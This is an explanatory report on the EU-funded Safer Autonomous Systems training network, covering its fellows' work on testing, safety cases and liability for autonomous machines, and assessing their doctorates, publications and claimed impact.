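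That figure applies only to the situations on the list. Proma and Alexander give the example of two people carrying a large sheet of glass along a corridor. A delivery robot recognises the people, mistakes the space between them for a gap and drives into the glass. If nobody put glass on the list, the tests could reach 100% coverage without including it. The T-junction experiments had no pedestrians or cyclists, so they provide no evidence about either.

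### When a working part is not good enough

The delivery robot's camera works, but it is not good enough to detect glass. Such a hazard is called a functional insufficiency. Ahmad Adee, a fellow at Bosch, studied such hazards in automated driving and, in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), worked on tracing how they spread through a system. Heavy rain, for instance, may weaken the reflections that reach a lidar. Although every part works as built, the software then receives too few points to recognise a car ahead, and the planner computes a path as if the road were empty.

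Engineers call the rain in this example a triggering condition. Adee, Gansch and colleagues looked for such conditions in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). Adee's framework used a lidar-based car detector as its case study, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The framework models the uncertainty with probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 1% of cars in ordinary weather and 10% in heavy rain, and that 5% of its encounters with cars happen in heavy rain. It then misses 1.45% of cars overall (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%), and about a third of the misses happen in heavy rain. The average alone doesn't show the effect of rain, but an engineer who knows about it can add a sensor or bar the car from driving in such weather.

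This approach shares a difficulty with situation coverage, because engineers have to identify a condition before they can give it a probability. But it does let them turn the failures they find into new entries on the list of situations to test.

### A trial on a real ship

Simulation can also mislead when the simulated sensors or movements differ from real ones, so tests on real machines remain necessary. Tianlei Miao, the fellow at RH Marine, worked on ships that sail themselves safely at low cost. Such a ship must first detect what is around it. Radar detects vessels that send no signal, but it also picks up false echoes. AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, covers only vessels that use it. Miao and colleagues combined the two to track several vessels at once.

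They then tested a real-time collision-avoidance algorithm for inland waterways and presented the experiment in 2022, in a paper that ETN-SAS lists. CORDIS also credits Miao with validating, on a real ship, a new method of combining sensor data. This is stronger evidence than a simulation for the encounters that the ship met, but it cannot establish how often the algorithm would fail, because a dangerous failure may be far too rare to appear in one trial.

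If a system completes *n* independent tests without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in 33. This rule assumes that the tests resemble real operation. Tests spread evenly across a list of conditions give rare fog as much weight as clear weather, so they don't meet that assumption.

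### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case needs more than one kind of test. In a post about Tahir's research, the University of York explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for five kinds of evidence for a vehicle: formal analysis, testing functions from the outside, testing based on the internal structure, driving on a closed course and driving on public roads. Tahir's simulations mainly test functions from the outside.

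Most engineers use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram, to set out the argument that links this evidence to claims. If somebody changes the software, the diagram may go out of date without anyone noticing. ETN SAS's *Author Archives* describes an alternative called SACM, a standard that can link the safety case automatically to a computer model of the system.

Fang Yan, a fellow at York, worked on generating such safety cases from system models. Yan's papers cover arguments that start from hazards, evidence from formal verification, and automated proofs about robots in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A simplified drilling rig shows how these fit together:

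1. The hazard analysis identifies a danger: the drill keeps turning while the pressure is too high.
2. This becomes a claim in the safety case: whenever the measured pressure exceeds the limit, the controller stops the drill.
3. Engineers model the controller as a state machine, a list of states such as "drilling" and "stopped" with rules for moving between them. They write the claim as a formula about this model.
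4. They prove that the formula holds in the starting state and that no move between states can break it. It must then hold after any number of moves.
5. The proof becomes the evidence under the claim. If the model changes, they have to run the proof again.

This proof covers every run of the model, whereas testing covers only the runs performed. It does not cover false readings from a pressure sensor or differences between the program and the model, so the safety case needs other evidence for those. It also does not address hazards that the first step missed. Even writing the formula is difficult for a machine-learning component, because it has no complete specification.

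### Keeping the argument up to date

Assumptions that are reasonable during design may prove wrong in use, so Pissoort wanted Yan's project to produce an "executable" safety case, with claims that a system could check while running. For example, one truck may follow another at a distance that depends on regular speed reports. A run-time monitor can measure how late the reports are, but the safety case records why the delay matters and which claim depends on it.

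According to CORDIS, Yan developed patterns for run-time safety cases in several applications and a tool to support them. The network's deliverables also include a report on executable models for autonomous drilling. Although a computer can detect late messages, people still have to rewrite the argument in a run-time safety case after an unexpected kind of accident.

Three other fellows worked on safety cases for particular technologies. Vibhu Gautam evaluated ways to structure safety cases for machine learning in self-driving cars and studied how a car should make decisions under uncertainty. Luis-Pedro Cobos, at HORIBA MIRA, worked on cybersecurity and software updates for vehicles, and joined Miao in applying a carmaker's approach to the security of autonomous ships.

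Haris Aftab developed a classification of failures and a safety case for chatbots that talk to patients. Aftab's group used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to sort patients' messages by intent and estimate how certain each result was. The work predates today's language models, which compose free text and can therefore fail in ways a sorting program cannot.

Safety cases for machine learning have since become an active research field, but they are not yet routine. In 2021, York researchers published AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine-learning components. University of York's *Research papers* lists extensions from 2025 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and for software that developers revise in short cycles. *The BIG Argument for Safety Cases*, also from 2025, is one of several papers on the overall argument. Yet as late as October 2025, York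 researchers published a case study on defining traceable safety requirements for one perception component in a car, a step that comes before any testing. Their 2026 papers include one on using causal models of the world as a basis for assurance.

Work on situation coverage has also continued, despite the results at the T-junction. In 2025, Proma and colleagues applied it to a drone in a mine and, together with methods for calculating probabilities, to a ground vehicle.

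### Who pays when something goes wrong

Even a system with a sound safety case may cause accidents. Orian Dheu, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, studied who should be liable for them. After an ordinary crash, a court can ask what the driver did wrong, but if there was no driver, the victim may have to find out whether the fault lay with the carmaker, a sensor supplier, the software or the operator. The companies involved hold most of the technical records. Pissoort wanted the project to balance the commercial interests of manufacturers and operators with safety and fair compensation. CORDIS reports that Dheu analysed the existing liability mechanisms and proposed a new framework to make the law more certain.

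EU law has changed considerably since Dheu began. The 1985 rules on defective products did not clearly cover software. Their replacement, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. It can make a manufacturer liable for harm from a faulty update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the victim has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, which applies to products placed on the market after that date.

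A court could well demand to see a company's safety case, which gives companies a reason to keep it accurate, though perhaps also to write it cautiously. The directive does not settle the liability of drivers and vehicle owners, and the rules on this still differ between countries. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, which would have made claims based on fault easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

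Dheu's research also dealt with people trusting robots too much, a problem that complicates the network's aim of winning public trust. The network's publications listed on CORDIS include a 2021 paper on this problem by Dheu, Aroyo and nine others in *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics*. Someone who overestimates a driving system may stop watching the road when the system still needs supervision, or use it in weather where nobody has shown it to be safe.

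The two concerns are compatible if the goal is trust that matches the evidence. A safety case helps because it includes the conditions under which its claim holds, but few passengers will read one. They are more likely to judge a car by how smoothly it drives, and a car can drive smoothly for years before it meets a situation its engineers did not consider.

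## What became of the fellows, and how to judge the result

SAS set out to make machines safer and, according to CORDIS's *Project description*, to train "highly skilled, responsible, future innovators". The EU also paid for each month a fellow was employed, so any judgement of the network should start with the fellows.

### Eighteen people in fifteen positions

ETN-SAS's February 2020 brochure, *European Training Network for Safer Autonomous Systems*, names the original 15 fellows. Three later left and the network replaced them, bringing the total to 18. Mohaddaseh Nikseresht succeeded Dejana Ugrenovic at KU Leuven. At York, Nawshin Mannan Proma succeeded Zaid Tahir, and Hasan Firoz succeeded Vibhu Gautam. The final report on CORDIS gives no reasons for the departures. It also misspells five names (Ahmad "Aden", Haris "After", "Orion" Dheu, Vibhu "Gautham" and "Nawhin" Proma), which could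 mislead anyone searching for these fellows.

"Unconfirmed" in the table means that the network's own lists, CORDIS and York's list of papers are inconclusive, not that a fellow failed to finish or to find work. University thesis catalogues and employers' pages may well have the missing information, but the table does not draw on them for most fellows.

| Position | Fellow | Host | Topic | Doctorate | Later post or activity |
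|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR1 | Raul Sena Ferreira | LAAS-CNRS | Run-time monitors | Awarded, 2023 | AI engineer, Continental Engineering Services (undated) |
| ESR2 | Yuan Liao | Fraunhofer | Self-adapting software | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR3 | João-Vitor Zacchi | Fraunhofer | Safety contracts | Unconfirmed | Co-author of a paper, September 2024; post unconfirmed |
| ESR4 | Dejana Ugrenovic | KU Leuven | Out-of-distribution data | Left the network early; unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
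| ESR4 | Mohaddaseh Nikseresht | KU Leuven | Software design and testing | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR5 | Aleksandr Ovechkin | KU Leuven | Reliable wireless links | Thesis, 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| ESR6 | Luca Vittorio Sartori | LAAS-CNRS | Virtual test worlds | Thesis, 2025 | Not found |
| ESR7 | Zaid Tahir | York | Situation coverage | Left the network early; unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR7 | Nawshin Mannan Proma | York | Operating conditions and road layouts | Unconfirmed | Author of papers, 2024–2026; post unconfirmed |
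| ESR8 | Ahmad Adee | Bosch | Functional insufficiencies | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR9 | Hassan Tirmizi | KU Leuven | Electromagnetic interference | Possible thesis, 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| ESR10 | Fang Yan | York | Run-time safety cases | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR11 | Vibhu Gautam | York | Safety cases for machine learning | Left the network early; unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR11 | Hasan Firoz | York | Simulink models | Unconfirmed | Co-author of a paper, August 2024; post unconfirmed |
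| ESR12 | Tianlei Miao | RH Marine | Autonomous sailing | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR13 | Haris Aftab | York | Clinical chatbots | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ESR14 | Luis Pedro Cobos Yelavives | HORIBA MIRA | Vehicle dependability | Thesis, 2022 | Unconfirmed |
| ESR15 | Orian Dheu | KU Leuven | Legal liability | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The replacements worked on different topics from their predecessors. Ugrenovic had worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs, while Nikseresht assessed software design and testing on a robot in a small-scale factory and published on soft errors, which are temporary faults such as a flipped bit in memory. Nikseresht's work was closer to the brochure's original plan for the position. Gautam had studied how to structure safety cases, while Firoz built models in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems.

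Successors probably also had less paid time. The grant covered only 15 full terms, so the EU would fund a successor only for the months that the departing fellow had not used, unless another position had months left over.

### How many doctorates

At least four fellows completed a thesis. ETN SAS's *PhD Thesis* page lists those by Cobos (2022), Ferreira (2023) and Ovechkin (2023), and a computer-science bibliography lists Sartori's (2025) in its entry *Luca Vittorio Sartori*. The best documented is Ferreira's *Runtime safety monitoring of ML-based perception functions in autonomous systems* (2023), from Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse.

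Tirmizi may be a fifth. CORDIS lists a 2023 item by Tirmizi and three co-authors, with KU Leuven as the publisher but no title or journal. The co-authors are Tirmizi's supervisors at KU Leuven, which would fit a thesis record.

Four out of 15 is a minimum, and the true number could be much higher. The network's list lacks Sartori's thesis, so it seems nobody updated it after the project ended. Seven of the 15 positions were at employers that do not award doctorates (CNRS, Fraunhofer and the three companies). Those fellows had to enrol at a university, and their theses would be in that university's catalogue. Cobos, for instance, worked at HORIBA MIRA, and the network's list does not include the university where Cobos enrolled.

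CORDIS's *Deliverables* page lists an item titled "15 PhDs Awarded", but all 15 positions cannot have produced a PhD by the time the network ended in April 2023, because the thesis of Sartori, the only holder of ESR6, is dated 2025. The title probably repeats a line from the original plan.

Sartori's case also shows why the end of a project is a bad time to count doctorates. The EU pays for at most three years, but Sartori finished the doctorate about six years after publishing a first paper on the topic in 2019. A count in April 2023 would have missed it, although the network helped to produce it.

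### Later work

Ferreira is the only fellow with a confirmed later job. Ferreira's personal page, which must date from 2023 or later because it mentions the completed doctorate, describes working as an AI engineer at Continental Engineering Services, a company outside the consortium. This is a good outcome for a programme meant to supply European industry with safety expertise, though it is the outcome for only one fellow.

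Proma has stayed active in research. The University of York lists six papers that Proma co-wrote, dated from April 2024 to February 2026. The latest is about systems that keep working when they leave their operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed them for. Proma had worked on such domains in the network.

Authorship alone does not show that a fellow held a job or earned a degree. York's list also includes a September 2024 paper by Zacchi, whom Fraunhofer employed as a fellow, so the list is clearly not limited to York staff. The paper is about evaluating safety requirements for machine learning when the measurements are uncertain. One of its co-authors, Simon Burton, had also written with Zacchi in 2021. Firoz co-wrote an August 2024 paper on the safety of drones in underground mines.

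### Supervision and collaboration

The main thing a training network offers over an ordinary doctorate is access to other organisations. SAS set this up by giving every position the planned mix of academic and outside supervisors, according to ETN SAS's *Team* page.

Some of these links led to papers. Ovechkin published with John Dawson of York, Adee with Peter Liggesmeyer of Kaiserslautern, and Sartori with Magnus Albert of Sick. Only two papers have two fellows as authors. One is by Aftab and Gautam, who both worked at York. In the other, Cobos and Miao applied a carmaker's security argument to ships. Joint papers are a narrow measure, since a fellow can learn a lot from a visit that never leads to one, but one paper between fellows of different employers is not much for a network of seven employers.

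### Publications against the target

The network's target was two conference papers and two journal papers per fellow, or 30 of each for 15 positions. The conference list on the network's site has 41 entries, counting the paper on the SENA monitor twice. The public list on CORDIS includes three conference papers that are missing from the site and omits two that the site includes.

| | Target | CORDIS | Network's site | Combined, without duplicates |
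|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 30 | 41 | 40 | 43 |
| Journal papers | 30 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The fellows therefore beat the conference target by more than 40% and reached about a quarter of the journal target.

The papers are also unevenly spread. Ferreira is an author of six conference papers, Ovechkin of five, and Sartori, Adee, Tirmizi, Yan and Cobos of four each. Zacchi and Miao have three each, and Ugrenovic, Tahir, Gautam and Aftab have two each. Of the eight journal papers, Dheu has three, Tirmizi two, and Ovechkin, Nikseresht and Miao one each. Thirteen of the 15 positions met the conference target and two met the journal target, but only Tirmizi's met both. Neither list includes a paper by Liao, Proma or Firoz.

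The journal shortfall is less serious than it looks, because computer scientists often publish their best work at selective conferences such as AAAI, where Ferreira's group presented its argument about out-of-distribution detection. The target of two journal papers and two conference papers did not suit the lawyers well either, since they mostly write for journals. The network's *Journal papers* page includes, for example, Dheu's article on the EU aviation regulator's plans for AI.

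A plain count of papers treats very different work as equal. At least five of the 43 conference papers appeared at workshops, including single-author papers by Sartori, Ferreira and Yan. Fellows were not always the lead authors. Zacchi is listed first on one of three papers, and Dheu is third of eleven authors on the article about trusting robots too much.

Both lists also omit later work, including Proma and Alexander's 2023 follow-up to the T-junction experiment and Ferreira and colleagues' survey of safety monitors, which credits the SAS grant. Ferreira and colleagues submitted the survey to *Computational Intelligence* in July 2022, during the project, and the journal accepted it in January 2025, almost two years after the project ended. The survey brings the journal total to nine.

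### Claims of impact and standards work

In its final report, the network claimed that its papers and workshops "clearly had a large impact" on research and industry. It gave no citation figures and named no product or company procedure that had changed as a result. The papers are evidence that the fellows did research that reviewers accepted, but showing impact would require evidence that other people used the results.

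There is some evidence that the fellows' work is still used, mostly by the groups that employed them. This shows continuity rather than uptake by outsiders. LAAS-CNRS cites Ferreira's work on its *Trustworthy AI* page when describing its current research on detecting a model's errors, protecting against them and measuring the safety gained. York has also kept working on situation coverage.

Since January 2025, LAAS-CNRS and the aerospace company Thales have supervised Mathieu Dario's doctoral project on run-time monitors for neural networks that detect runways. This is the closest thing to evidence that SAS research has spread to a new industry. The subject is very close to Ferreira's and the laboratory is the same, but Dario's description of the project does not mention SAS, so a connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

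The network reported that "various beneficiaries and partner organizations" had been active in standards committees. This claim is about the organisations, not the fellows, and a company like Bosch would have reasons to take part in car-safety standards whether or not it employed a doctoral researcher under this grant. The final report does not name a committee member, or any proposal or clause that came out of the network's research. Its list of standards includes "IEC SC42", which is presumably the international committee on AI standards rather than a standard.

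The dates help to sort the remaining three:

- ISO 26262 got its second edition in December 2018, before the fellows were due to start research.
- UL 4600 first appeared in April 2020, when the fellows had been at work for a year at most.
- ISO 21448 appeared in June 2022 and deals with functional insufficiencies, the subject of Adee's research at Bosch. It is the likeliest place to find a contribution from a fellow.

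Even for ISO 21448, a shared subject is weak evidence of influence, because Adee may have followed the draft standard rather than shaped it. Committee membership lists or written comments on the drafts could show which happened.

### What a comparison would require

Even if every fellow earned a doctorate and got a good job in safety engineering, this would not establish that SAS was the cause. The universities and companies chose the fellows from applicants willing to move abroad for a doctorate, and such people might have done well anywhere. York, KU Leuven and LAAS-CNRS also had doctoral students with other funding. Even single papers can be hard to attribute. For example, the survey by Ferreira and colleagues credits both SAS and a French national AI programme.

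There is no comparison group of similar people who did not take part. The 2018 call could provide one, because far more proposals passed the quality threshold than the EU could fund. Proposals just above and just below the funding line had nearly the same marks, so the teams of supervisors behind them were probably of similar quality. A researcher could follow both groups' doctoral students for eight or ten years and compare how many finished, where they worked and what they published.

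SAS alone is too small to show whether the network made a difference. In a hypothetical case, 12 of its 15 positions lead to a doctorate (80%), compared with 10 of 15 (67%) in a comparison group. Even if the network made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in three. An evaluation would have to pool dozens of networks, and it would then assess the funding scheme and add little about SAS in particular.
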